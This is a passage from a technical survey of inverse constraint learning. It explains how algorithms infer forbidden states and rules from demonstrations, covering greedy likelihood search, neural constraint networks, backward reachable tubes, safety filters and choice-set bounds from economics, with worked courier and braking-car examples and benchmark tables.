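and otherwise it is zero. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula is exact only when actions have predictable results.) The probability of several independent demonstrations is the product of their separate probabilities. The observer knows the rewards, so the numerators are the same for every constraint that permits all the demonstrations, and only Z(C) varies. Each trajectory that C removes makes Z(C) smaller and the demonstrations more probable.

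Suppose a courier has four routes across town: over the square (reward 3), through the arcade (2), past the park (1) and past the station (0). The exponentials of these rewards are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1. The observer sees three trips, two through the arcade and one past the park.

| Forbidden routes | Z | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 0.5% |
| Station | 30.2 | 0.5% |
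| Square | 11.1 | 10.8% |
| Square and station | 10.1 | 14.4% |
| Square and park | 8.4 | 0 |

Forbidding the square makes the three trips 22 times as probable. Forbidding the station as well raises their probability by another third, although the evidence that the station is forbidden is very weak. If only the square were forbidden, a courier would pass the station on 9 per cent of trips, so three trips in a row would all miss it about 75 per cent of the time.

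Each unseen route that the algorithm forbids raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the algorithm may forbid any set of state-action pairs, the best answer under pure maximum likelihood is always to forbid every pair that does not appear in the demonstrations.

### A greedy search with a stopping rule

Scobee and Sastry avoid this answer by adding constraints one at a time and stopping early. Each candidate constraint forbids a single state, action or feature, such as a type of terrain. In each round, the algorithm predicts how the demonstrator would behave under the constraints found so far and calculates what share of the predicted trajectories would violate each candidate. It then adds the candidate with the largest share among those that no demonstration violates.

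Finding the best combination of candidates is a version of the maximum coverage problem, for which no fast exact method is known. However, the greedy search is guaranteed to remove at least 75 per cent as much probability in two rounds as the best pair of constraints, and at least 70 per cent as much in three rounds as the best three. The guaranteed figure never falls below 63 per cent, however many rounds the search runs.

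The algorithm stops when adding another constraint would reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted distributions of trajectories by too little. If a share p of the predicted trajectories would touch the new constraint, forbidding it lowers the divergence by −log(1 − p). Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm forbids an unseen candidate only if more than 9.5 per cent of the predicted trajectories would touch it. In the courier's case, it forbids the square, which 64 per cent would touch. It then stops, because only 9 per cent would touch the station.

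They chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but the amount of evidence ought to matter. If the courier makes 100 trips and never passes the station, the algorithm still leaves that route open, although a courier free to use it would avoid it on all 100 trips only about once in 12,500 times. After a single trip, the algorithm forbids an unused route that would be expected on one trip in ten, even though skipping such a route once is unsurprising. More demonstrations help indirectly because they cover more places. In simulations, the share of false constraints fell as the number of demonstrations grew.

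One simulation used a 9-by-9 grid with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found the constraints that had shaped the paths but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Someone heading for the bottom right corner would almost never move that way even if allowed, so the absence of such moves was little evidence of a ban.

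Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle. They first learned a reward from walks across the empty floor. Those walks are better evidence of what people want than an assumption that everyone takes the shortest path. They then divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and looked for forbidden ones. The algorithm detected the obstacle but left some of its cells unmarked, because the marked cells already made walks through the others unlikely. It also marked three cells outside the obstacle. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, at the risk of wrongly marking more cells outside it.

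### A neural network in place of the list

An algorithm cannot check every state when a robot's position and speed vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the forbidden set with a neural network that gives each state-action pair a score φ between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps, so a single very low score rules out the whole trajectory.

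Training alternates between two steps. First, a reinforcement learner finds a soft-optimal policy under the current scores. Then the network's parameters move in the direction

(average gradient of log φ over the demonstrations) − (average gradient of log φ over the policy's trajectories)

This raises the scores where the demonstrator went and lowers them where the policy went. When the policy behaves like the demonstrator, the two averages cancel.

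A flexible network could still forbid almost everything outside the demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows as the scores of trajectories fall below 1, which is meant to favour the fewest constraints that explain the behaviour. But the gradient and the penalty both use only trajectories from the demonstrator and the policy. The network extrapolates to all other trajectories, so its design and starting parameters also help determine which of the equally well-fitting constraints the algorithm returns.

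These choices can go unnoticed until someone uses the constraint for another task. In Anwar and colleagues' experiment with the simulated ant, which had to stay to the right of a line, their method and a variant of the imitation method GAIL both matched the demonstrator. They then applied the learned constraints to a simpler robot that had to move in a circle, and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from their method allowed the new robots to perform as well as a demonstrator. The GAIL variant's constraint prevented every violation but forbade so much that the robots earned less than unconstrained robots, even though violations ended the unconstrained robots' episodes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, since the methods differ in other ways.

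### What the smallest constraint leaves out

The two rules for settling ties can give opposite answers. If a driver wants to go at 50 and always does, the behaviour fits every speed limit from 50 upwards. Pure maximum likelihood returns a limit of 50, because the lowest compatible limit rules out the most alternatives, while a preference for the smallest sufficient constraint returns no limit.

A minimal constraint leaves out every real prohibition on things the demonstrator did not want to do, such as the earlier ban on moving up and to the left. If the station route is closed to couriers, an algorithm that looks for the smallest explanation may never report it, because the square alone explains most of the courier's behaviour. The omission is harmless as long as a robot has the same goals as the courier, but a robot with a parcel for the station will enter the closed area.

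Minimality is still defensible, because most actions are permitted in most places and a robot that treats everything unseen as forbidden can do nothing new. Which rule is better depends on whether a violation or a failed task would be worse, and the demonstrations contain no information about that.

### The feasible cost set

The feasible set of Yue and colleagues is minimal. Among the cost functions that make the demonstrator's policy optimal, it contains only those that make the fewest state-action pairs more costly than the demonstrator's own behaviour.

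They pick out those pairs using the reward advantage, which is the extra reward the demonstrator would collect by taking a given action once and then returning to their usual policy. A similar comparison applies to cost.

| Kind of state-action pair | Does the demonstrator take it? | Reward advantage | Expected cost, compared with the demonstrator's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-consistent | Yes | Any | Equal |
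| Constraint-violating | No | Positive | Higher |
| Non-critical | No | Zero or negative | No higher |

For example, a courier under a total ban walks round a square for a reward of 9, when crossing it would give 10 and a detour past the station would give 7. Walking round is expert-consistent, crossing is constraint-violating and the detour is non-critical. The courier's behaviour is also compatible with a ban on the detour, but the definition excludes any cost function that bans it. So if the station is in fact closed, the true cost function is not in the feasible set.

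Yue and colleagues are less consistent about ties in reward. They explain informally that a different path earning as much as the demonstrator's must break the constraint, but in their lemma an action with zero advantage is non-critical. The lemma is safer to rely on, because a demonstrator may be indifferent between two permitted paths.

They also give an explicit formula for the costs in the set:

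c(s, a) = A(s, a) × ζ(s, a) + [V(s) − γ × (the expected value of V at the next state)]

The first term assigns a cost to actions that would have earned more reward, where A is the reward advantage and ζ is a nonnegative factor that scales this cost. The bracketed term is potential shaping, where V(s) is the total cost that the demonstrator expects to incur from state s onwards.

For a hard constraint, V is zero everywhere because the demonstrator never incurs any cost. Since costs are never negative, the cost must be positive exactly where the reward advantage is positive. The feasible set therefore contains infinitely many cost functions that all forbid the same actions and differ only in the size of the cost, which could be 0.1 or 5 for crossing the square.

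The method can identify these actions with certainty because it assumes so much knowledge of the demonstrator. The observer must know what the demonstrator would do in every state where a permitted course of action remains, including states the demonstrator would never reach. If taking one unusual action and then following the usual policy would earn more than the usual policy alone, and everything after that action is safe, the action must be forbidden. For soft constraints, Yue and colleagues also require that the demonstrator never randomises. This excludes the courier from the first section, who used up a budget by crossing on a quarter of trips.

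### Exploring to estimate the set

In practice the observer has to estimate both the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy. Yue and colleagues study a learner that moves through the environment and sees which action the demonstrator would take in each state it reaches. They calculate an upper bound on the error in the estimated cost of each state-action pair, and this bound shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of visits.

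Their first exploration strategy, BEAR, uses this bound as a reward, so the learner explores where its estimates could be most wrong. The second, PCSE, considers only policies that might be optimal, meaning those with nearly the highest reward and an estimated cost close to the budget or below it. This avoids sampling behaviour that no sensible agent would choose.

For BEAR, the number of samples needed is at most of the order of

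σ² × |S||A| / ((1 − γ)² × ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε is the acceptable error in a policy's total cost. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples. The quantity σ grows as γ approaches 1, and also as the smallest nonzero reward advantage shrinks, because an action that is only slightly tempting is hard to tell from one that is not tempting at all. The bound for PCSE is never larger than the one for BEAR.

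With enough samples, both strategies probably produce a set in which every cost is close to one in the true feasible set, and every cost in the true set is close to one in the learned set. But the true set is the minimal one, which covers only the constraints needed to explain the demonstrator's behaviour. In tests on four grids where 5 per cent of moves were random, PCSE used samples more efficiently than five other strategies, including BEAR. On two of the grids, the learned constraint never fully matched the real one, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the demonstrator's best behaviour. Further exploration would not reveal these cells to a method that looks only for the minimal constraints.

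### A budget for each trip or for the average

Every algorithm also assumes a form for the constraint before it sees any data. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rule against using more than 3 units of energy, which could apply to every trip or only to the average. Suppose a robot uses 2 units on half its trips and 4 on the rest. An observer who assumes the limit applies to every trip concludes that it is at least 4, while one who assumes it applies to the average concludes that it is at least 3.

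Gaurav and colleagues learn soft constraints. Their procedure alternates between learning policies and constraints, much as Kim and colleagues' game does, but it chooses each new cost function to maximise the lowest cost among the policies found so far while keeping the demonstrator's cost within the budget. If no other policy that satisfies the constraint earns as much reward as the demonstrator's, the procedure converges to a policy that behaves as the demonstrator does.

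This is a guarantee about behaviour, and Gaurav and colleagues say that their method may not find the true constraint. Among the cost functions that fit, it favours those that rule out as many rival policies as possible, which is almost the reverse of minimality. But the rivals are policies that earn a lot of reward, so the method should be less likely than pure maximum likelihood to forbid places that nobody would want to visit.

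The practical version penalizes a weighted mixture of the policies instead of the policy with the lowest penalty, and so loses the guarantee. Its learned constraints still had a lower mean squared error than those from Anwar and colleagues' method in four simulated environments. The error was 0.08 against 0.11 where the gap was smallest and 0.02 against 0.21 where it was largest. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that the older method may need more careful tuning for each constraint.

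### Rules about order

Some rules depend on what has already happened. For example, a nurse may enter a ward only after washing their hands. A set of forbidden places cannot express this rule, because the ward is sometimes permitted. An observer who assumes such a set and sees the nurse enter will conclude that the ward is always permitted. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a broader class of constraints that assign a cost to a whole trajectory, and this cost need not be a sum of costs for separate steps.

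*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such rules as formulas in temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The method keeps a population of formulas, swaps parts between them and makes random changes. A formula scores well if it rejects many trajectories from the policies learned so far, but scores zero if it rejects any demonstration. A penalty on length breaks ties in favour of shorter formulas.

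In one simulated task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 away from red regions at all times, and more than 0.25 away from blue ones until coming within 0.08 of green. The method returned a formula with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081, but it required avoiding red only until reaching green. The two rules agree on most trajectories, but if a trajectory begins at green, the learned formula doesn't forbid red at all. Of the trajectories that obeyed the learned formula, 1.3 per cent broke the true rule. In another task, where the robot had to visit red, green and blue in that order, 18.5 per cent did.

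Cho and colleagues also tested three methods that assume constraints on single states and actions, including those of Anwar and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues. All the methods received the features that appear in the true rules. In new environments, the three methods' policies broke the rules on more than 85 per cent of trajectories in every task. The logic method did much better overall, but its policies still broke the rule on 63 per cent of trajectories when inserting a peg into a hole tilted at a new angle. Many of those violations were very small, and Cho and colleagues attribute some of them to a policy learner that can break rules to gain reward.

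### How well do learned constraints prevent violations?

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods on the same simulated tasks. They made each constraint binding, meaning that an agent that ignored it would tend to break it. One method learns a distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint. The table shows the share of trajectories in which the learned policies broke the true constraint.

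| Task | GAIL variant | Plain classifier | Maximum likelihood | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner (half-cheetah) | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum on a cart | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed limit | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, minimum distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

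No method was best on every task. The pendulum task requires unusual precision because the best permitted strip is only 0.005 wide. The cart earns ten times as much reward to the left of −0.01 as on the right-hand side of the track, but it must not go past −0.015. Low violation rates can also be misleading. On the highway, the GAIL variant broke the constraints least often but earned by far the lowest rewards, partly because it often drove off the road.

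Liu and colleagues also drew the learned constraints on four small grids. Most of the methods closely matched the demonstrator's policy, but the constraints they learned were very different from the true ones and usually larger, even for the two methods that penalise large constraints. In theory a minimal constraint forbids too little, but in these tests the penalty was too weak to produce one, and the learned constraints forbade too much.

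SafeQIL, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), trains a classifier to estimate how closely a state resembles the demonstrated ones, and does not try to recover a constraint. The weaker the resemblance, the more a penalty replaces the task reward. The method also discourages the learner from valuing unfamiliar states more highly than demonstrated ones. When several constraints fit the demonstrations, SafeQIL therefore treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe, but it still rewards actions that lead back to familiar ones.

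People used a keyboard to give 40 demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks, without breaking any constraint. The table gives the average cost of violations per episode, followed by the average reward.

| | Reaching goals | Circling inside a boundary | Pressing buttons | Pushing a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrators | 0; 11.4 | 0; 24.3 | 0; 14.1 | 0; 7.5 |
| SafeQIL | 34.2; 5.3 | 29.3; 27.1 | 70.1; −3.8 | 57.2; −0.6 |
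| Distribution over constraints | 63.0; 21.9 | 5.5; 26.3 | 34.7; −14.1 | 55.8; −9.1 |
| Anwar and colleagues' method, safer of two settings | 42.8; −0.5 | 34.1; 8.2 | 145.9; −15.8 | 178.8; 1.2 |
| Learner with no constraint | 49.2; 27.5 | 392.2; 58.8 | 299.3; 19.5 | 245.4; 1.5 |

In the goal task, the method that learns a distribution over constraints had a higher cost than the learner with no constraint. The comparison is a little unfair because the two use different reinforcement learning algorithms. But when Papadopoulos and Vouros ran the constraint method's underlying algorithm without a constraint, it had a cost of 57 to 61, so the learned constraint made practically no difference.

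All the learned constraints reduced violations in the circling task, where the only constraint was a boundary. In the button task, SafeQIL and the distribution method violated constraints much less than the unconstrained learner but earned negative rewards, so they were safer partly because they failed to do the task. The box-pushing task was too hard even for the unconstrained learner, which earned a fifth of the reward that people did.

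No learner in this study received the true costs, so the results do not show how many violations came from a wrong constraint and how many from poor control. The earlier benchmark is a better test because Liu and colleagues gave an agent the true constraint in the robot tasks. That agent learned to stay in the permitted region, which suggests that most of the violations in those tasks came from errors in the learned constraints.

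## Does the learned constraint describe the rule, or the limits of the body that obeyed it?

A car that brakes at b m/s² from a speed of v m/s needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², that is 40 metres, so a careful driver stays at least 40 metres from a wall at that speed. A careful driver whose car brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 25 metres. Both drivers obey the same rule, not to hit the wall, but an observer who records their distances and speeds finds two different limits.

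Qadri and colleagues proved in 2025 that inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube rather than the forbidden set alone, even when the reward is known and the demonstrations are perfect. The tube contains the forbidden set and every state from which entering it is inevitable, all of which a demonstrator must avoid to obey the rule. For the car with the weaker brakes, the tube contains every combination of distance d and speed v with d < v²/10. If disturbances such as gusts of wind can push the machine about, the tube contains every state from which the worst possible disturbances would force it into the forbidden set.

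### Why the learner finds the tube

The proof covers a single round of the game Kim and colleagues use, played by a perfect solver. It assumes that forbidden states have infinite cost and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal.

No policy can keep the demonstrator safe once it is inside the tube, so it never enters. Every state outside the tube has at least one safe way to continue, and a soft-optimal demonstrator takes each safe action some of the time. Over unlimited demonstrations, it therefore visits every reachable state outside the tube and none inside it.

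The learner's first policy is also soft-optimal but has no constraint yet, so it sometimes enters the tube. The constraint player then looks for the costs that most increase this policy's total cost relative to the demonstrator's. It puts an infinite cost on exactly the states in the tube, because an infinite cost there adds nothing to the demonstrator's total, while one on any other state would make that total infinite.

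Demonstrators who are not soft-optimal can give the same result if their tasks are varied enough that, together, they visit every safe state, which is a strong assumption. On the pond with the forbidden ring, if every courier started on the bank, we could not tell from their routes whether the middle was forbidden too. The learner would mark the middle as forbidden because nobody is ever seen there, and that inference is sound only if some courier would have started there had it been safe.

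### Rules that share a tube

Let F be the forbidden set, T its tube, and G any set that contains F and lies inside T. Without disturbances, the rules "stay out of F", "stay out of G" and "stay out of T" permit exactly the same paths. A path that avoids G also avoids F, because F is part of G. A path that avoids F for ever never enters T, so it also avoids G. No record of this machine's behaviour can therefore distinguish these rules. The demonstrations bound the rule from outside, since F must lie somewhere within T.

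Suppose a sign 10 metres from the wall limits speed there to 10 m/s. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop from that speed, so its driver must slow to 10 m/s to avoid the wall, with or without the sign. A driver whose car brakes at 8 m/s² could safely pass the same point at 12.6 m/s. If that driver is in a hurry and still slows to 10 m/s, they are following a rule about speed as well as avoiding the wall.

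We can still prove that the rule forbids some states in the tube. Suppose the machine moves in discrete steps, and take a state in T where it could stay put, or from which it could step straight out of T. The rule must forbid that state, because otherwise a machine there could carry on safely for ever and the state would not be in T. For any other state in T, we can't tell whether the rule forbids it, because every step from it leads to another state in T, and a rule that forbade only the rest of T would have the same tube.

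The behaviour of a machine that can stop instantly in any state therefore reveals the whole rule, because every state in its tube is provably forbidden, which makes the tube identical to the forbidden set. A driver's behaviour reveals much less. A car moving at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the wall, can neither stay in that state nor get back to safety, so the driver's behaviour cannot show whether a rule forbids the state or the driver avoids it only because the car could not brake in time.

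### Two cars and a round obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car whose state consists of its position and heading. With no control input, it rolls forward at a speed of 0.6. An agile version can change that speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. A less agile version has a limit of 0.7 on both. A disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. The rule is to stay out of a circle of radius 1.

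In full reverse, the agile car backs up at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Suppose each faces the obstacle along one axis while the disturbance pushes it forward at 0.6. The agile car can still back away, but the other drifts towards the obstacle at 0.5 and has to turn before it can escape, so it needs to react earlier.

The researchers trained a demonstrator for each car with full knowledge of the obstacle, and collected about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They used the multi-task game to fit a neural network that scored each state between −1 and 1, and treated states scoring above 0.6 as forbidden. Separately, they calculated the true tubes with a standard solver on a grid of 8 million states.

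The learned sets looked much like the calculated tubes, and the less agile car had both the larger learned set and the larger tube. The likeness alone would be weak evidence, because too few demonstrations also make a learned constraint too large. Qadri and colleagues blame limited coverage for the remaining errors; they stopped at 150 tasks because each extra one meant training another full policy. The difference between the cars is better evidence, since the obstacle and the learning method were the same for both.

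For the agile car, the tube was hardly bigger than the obstacle. Earlier studies also mostly used agile robots, and Qadri and colleagues think this gave the impression that these methods recover the forbidden set itself.

### Giving the constraint to another machine

A constraint learned from a more agile machine leaves out states from which a less agile one can no longer avoid failure. If a car with brakes of 5 m/s² inherits the 25-metre limit, it may travel at 20 m/s until it is 25 metres from the wall. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the wall at 12 m/s. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a less agile car would probably enter the forbidden set while learning a policy under the agile car's constraint.

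This danger comes from treating every state outside the learned set as safe. A planner that looks further ahead will find that a car with the weaker brakes, at 20 m/s and 25 metres away, is bound to break the inherited constraint a moment later, so it will correctly keep the car 40 metres away. If the new machine can do nothing the demonstrator's machine couldn't do, its tube is at least as large. The learned constraint then lies between the rule and the new machine's tube, so it permits the same paths as the rule. Any machine that stays out of an exactly learned tube for ever also stays out of the forbidden set, because the tube contains that set. A robot that learns by trial and error, or checks only its next step, does not have this protection.

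For a car with better brakes, the inherited constraint is too cautious. With brakes of 8 m/s², the car has to start slowing 15 metres earlier than necessary under the 40-metre limit, and takes 4 seconds to cover the last 40 metres instead of 3.25. If it is already doing 20 m/s at 30 metres from the wall, it can still stop in time, but a planner that enforces the constraint finds no solution because the car's current state is forbidden. Similarly, the learned tubes of two obstacles can meet in the middle of a gap that an agile machine could drive through. Yue and colleagues study when a transferred constraint still allows a policy close to the best one, which is a separate question from whether the policy is safe.

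Even the same car can have different physical limits on a wet day. Liu and colleagues illustrate their survey with cars merging on a highway, where the distance a driver must keep grows with speed and in bad weather. They present this as a constraint that depends on context, but a fixed rule against collisions would produce much of the same pattern. If rain cuts a car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², its stopping distance at 20 m/s rises from 40 to 50 metres. An observer who learned the 40-metre limit in dry weather and applied it in the rain would be using a constraint that fits a car with stronger braking.

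### Intersecting the tubes of different machines

To recover the rule, Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. Each tube contains the forbidden set, so their intersection does too. The intersection equals the forbidden set if, from every state outside that set, at least one of the machines can still avoid entering it.

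Not every difference between the machines helps. The tube of the car with better brakes lies inside the tube of the car with weaker ones, so adding the weaker car to the collection changes nothing. But suppose the obstacle is a narrow post, and a third car has hardly any brakes but can swerve 2 metres in one second, which is enough to clear the post. At a speed of v metres per second, this car needs v metres of warning.

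| Speed | Distance needed to brake at 5 m/s² | Distance needed to swerve | Limit after intersecting the two tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 20 m | 20 m |

The intersection is smaller than either tube, since braking works better at low speeds and swerving at high ones. It still forbids being 15 metres from the post at 20 m/s, which the rule does not prohibit. Showing that a car may be 1 metre from the post at 20 m/s would require a demonstration in a car that could brake at 200 m/s² or swerve equally implausibly hard. For ordinary machines, the intersection is therefore likely to remain an outer bound on the rule, though a tighter one than any single machine gives.

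Intersecting the learned constraints also requires all the demonstrators to obey the same rule, which they don't if, say, lorries have a lower speed limit than cars. The intersection can remove a state that one constraint wrongly forbids, but it drops any forbidden state that even one constraint misses.

If a new machine plans ahead and is no more capable than one of the demonstrators' machines, it gains nothing from the intersection, because that demonstrator's tube already permits it the same paths as the rule. The intersection matters for machines that can do something no single demonstrator's machine could, such as a car that both brakes and swerves well.

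### Separating the rule from the dynamics

A learner can avoid part of the problem by limiting what the constraint may depend on. Chou and colleagues' 2018 method searches for the forbidden set in a constraint space that the researcher chooses. If that space contains only positions, observations of slow drivers 30, 10 and 1 metres from the wall show that each of those positions is safe. The learned constraint then forbids the wall but not the braking distance in front of it.

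However, this choice leaves the learner unable to represent some real constraints. The sign that limits speed 10 metres from the wall sets a rule that depends on both position and speed, so a learner that considers only positions would conclude that any speed is allowed there. The choice also doesn't always remove the tube. Above a weir, there may be a stretch of river where the current is faster than a person can row. A rower will avoid that stretch at any speed and heading, so a learner that considers only positions will mark all of it as forbidden, even for a motorboat. Qadri and colleagues suggest using features designed not to depend on the dynamics, provided the new machine can match the demonstrator's behaviour on those features.

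An observer who knows exactly how the demonstrator reacts to danger can do better still. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of robots that carry a load together when only some of them know about an obstacle. Each robot has a safety filter that changes its intended action only as much as needed to keep a safety margin h from shrinking by more than a fixed fraction at each step. For a round obstacle, h is the squared distance to its centre minus the square of a safety radius.

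Suppose a robot on a line is at position 7 and intends to move to 4. The obstacle is centred at 0 with a safety radius of 1, so h is 7² − 1 = 48. If h may at most halve, it must still be 24 after the move, and the filter stops the robot at 5. An observer who took this for the edge of the obstacle would put the edge 4 metres too near. One who knows the radius and the halving rule can solve

(5 − θ)² − 1 = ½ × [(7 − θ)² − 1]

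for the centre θ, which gives 0 or 6. The filter held the robot back from 4, so the obstacle must be on that side, and θ is 0.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a single filtered action is enough to locate an obstacle of this kind, provided the filter is actively correcting the robot and the robot can move in enough directions. In 100 simulated runs with two or three obstacles each, the method found 90 per cent of the obstacles, with an average position error of 0.001. When the demonstrating robot was simply banned from entering the circle, with no gradual margin, the method found only 19 per cent, mainly because that robot reacted only after its partner had collided. An observer who knows the filter can therefore learn from the same early reaction that misleads an uninformed one.

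The method requires the observer to see the intended action as well as the corrected one, which nobody can do with a human driver. If the rule that keeps the robots at a set distance from each other is also active, there is one more unknown than there are equations, and the solver returns an answer close to its initial guess. The convergence theorem for this case shows that the solver converges to an answer, but not that the answer is the true obstacle.

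Wrong beliefs about the dynamics lead to wrong beliefs about the rule. Suppose a driver at 20 m/s starts to brake 40 metres before a wall, which is as late as is safe if the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s². Fog hides the wall from an observer, who knows only the car's speed, where it starts to brake, and that the driver brakes as late as is safe. An observer who assumes braking of 8 m/s² will place the wall 15 metres too near. One who assumes 4 m/s² will place it 10 metres too far away, which is more dangerous. Near the true value, an error of 0.1 m/s² in the assumed braking shifts the wall's estimated position by about 0.8 metres.

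Zhang and colleagues prove that when the learned dynamics contain small errors, the recovered constraint shifts by at most the error in the model's parameters multiplied by a sensitivity factor, plus terms that shrink with the square of the error. The result requires each constraint to be clearly binding or clearly slack, because otherwise a small error in the model could change which constraints bind.

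Their neural method has a related difficulty with delayed violations. For the running robot, none of the imagined variants that earned more reward broke the position constraint after one step, but 83 per cent were breaking it at the 24th. Training raises the average score along each variant, so it can also raise the scores of the early states that led to the violation. Some of these may belong to the tube, but from others the robot could still have turned back.

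### A use for the tube

For a safety filter, the tube is more useful than the rule. A filter given only the wall's position has no basis for intervening 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, when it is already too late to avoid a collision. It needs the set of states from which it can still keep the machine safe, and the largest such set is everything outside the tube.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* builds filters on this basis. The method learns a constraint with a variant of the multi-task game, uses it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains a second network on the labels. This network is a control barrier function, which gives each state a score. An ordinary controller pursues the task without regard to safety, and the filter changes its actions as little as it can to keep the score from falling below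 zero. The researchers compared this filter with one trained on the true labels.

| Simulated system | Learned labels: collisions; successes | True labels: collisions; successes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0%; 80.6% | 0%; 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2%; 99.8% | 0.6%; 99.4% |
| Car with a fixed speed | 1.8%; 97.6% | 0.3%; 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1%; 77.2% | 1.5%; 98.0% |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadrotor. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that replaced the filter with a search over a coarse grid of controls during training. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3 per cent and its success rate rose to 87.6 per cent.

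These filters run on the same system that produced the demonstrations, so the tube is the right size for it. The demonstrations still left gaps in coverage. The stopping robot's were concentrated around the obstacle, and the learned constraint also marked open ground further away as forbidden. The results also depended heavily on the score above which a state counted as unsafe, which the researchers set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the system.

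## What can be bounded when nobody sees which options a person had?

A courier who never uses a gate may dislike the path behind it, have found the gate locked, or never have noticed it. Most of the methods so far leave out the last possibility, because they assume that the demonstrator compared every permitted course of action. Economists who study shoppers, patients or commuters can rarely assume this, because their data usually show what each person picked but not what the shop had in stock, which hospitals the doctor mentioned or which brands the person had heard of. A person's choice set is the set of options that were open to them, or that they considered. Even without a record of the choice sets, an observer can often put bounds on what people want, and sometimes on which options they had.

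### Three options and four assumptions

Suppose 50 per cent of people choose option a, 30 per cent choose b and 20 per cent choose c. The conclusions an observer can draw from these shares depend on what the observer assumes about the choice sets or the preferences.

| What the observer assumes | What follows from the choices |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all three options | 50 per cent like a best, 30 per cent b and 20 per cent c |
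| Everyone had at least two | At most 50 per cent rank a last, at most 70 per cent b and at most 80 per cent c |
| Anyone may have had only one | Nothing about preferences |
| Everyone likes c best | c was open to exactly 20 per cent |

The second row holds because nobody with two options picks their worst. The half who chose a don't rank it last, so at most the other half do. This bound is sharp, since everyone who chose b or c could rank a last. The same assumption doesn't limit how many people like a best. It could be nobody, if those who chose a were all missing their favourite, or everybody, if none of those who chose b or c had a as an option.

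In the third row, each person may have taken the only option they had. The observer can still learn something by assuming a limit on how often that happens. Suppose each person, whatever their tastes, had at most a 20 per cent chance of facing a single option. People who rank a last choose it only when they have nothing else, so at most 20 per cent of them choose it. If their share of the population is m, then at most (1 − m) + 0.2m of all people choose a. Since half of all people chose a, m is at most 62.5 per cent.

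The last row is like the case of the driver who is known to want to drive at 70 but drives at 50. If we know that everyone prefers c, we can tell that something kept 80 per cent of people from it, but not whether that was a rule, an empty shelf or inattention. For the other options, even if we know everyone's full ranking, we can only bound the share of people who had them. Suppose everyone ranks c first, b second and a third. People who chose a had neither b nor c, those who chose b did not have c but may have had a, and those who chose c may also have had a, b or both. So b was open to between 30 and 50 per cent of people, and a to between 50 and 100 per cent.

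### From three options to many

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, turn the second row of the table into a general method. The observer knows the full list of n options and assumes that every choice set contains at least κ of them, where κ is 2 or more. The observer assumes nothing else about the choice sets, so they may depend on preferences in any way. For example, cautious people may see only safe options.

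If a person's choice set contains at least κ of the n options, it leaves out at most n − κ. Even if the missing options are the person's favourites, the person chooses the next best, so the choice is always among their top n − κ + 1. With three options and κ = 2, everyone chooses one of their top two.

The model thus predicts a set of possible choices for each person instead of a single one, and the set varies with the person's tastes. Mathematicians call this a random set. To check whether a proposed distribution of tastes fits the data, the observer takes every group K with fewer than κ options and checks that

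share of people who choose something in K ≤ share who have something in K among their n − κ + 1 favourites

If prices or other observed circumstances differ between people, the inequality must hold for each combination of circumstances.

The true distribution of tastes satisfies these conditions. Barseghyan and colleagues use a theorem that Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 to show that no other conditions are needed. If a distribution satisfies all the inequalities, some assignment of choice sets reproduces the observed choices exactly, so the bounds are sharp.

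A proposed distribution of tastes has to be checked against groups of options as well as single ones. Suppose there are four options, a to d, and κ = 3, so that everyone picks one of their top two. 40 per cent choose a, 40 per cent choose b, and 10 per cent choose each of the others. If a and b were the top two for 60 per cent of people, and c and d for the remaining 40 per cent, each option would pass on its own, since 40 is less than 60 and 10 is less than 40. But 80 per cent of people chose a or b, and only 60 per cent would have either among their top two, so this distribution is impossible.

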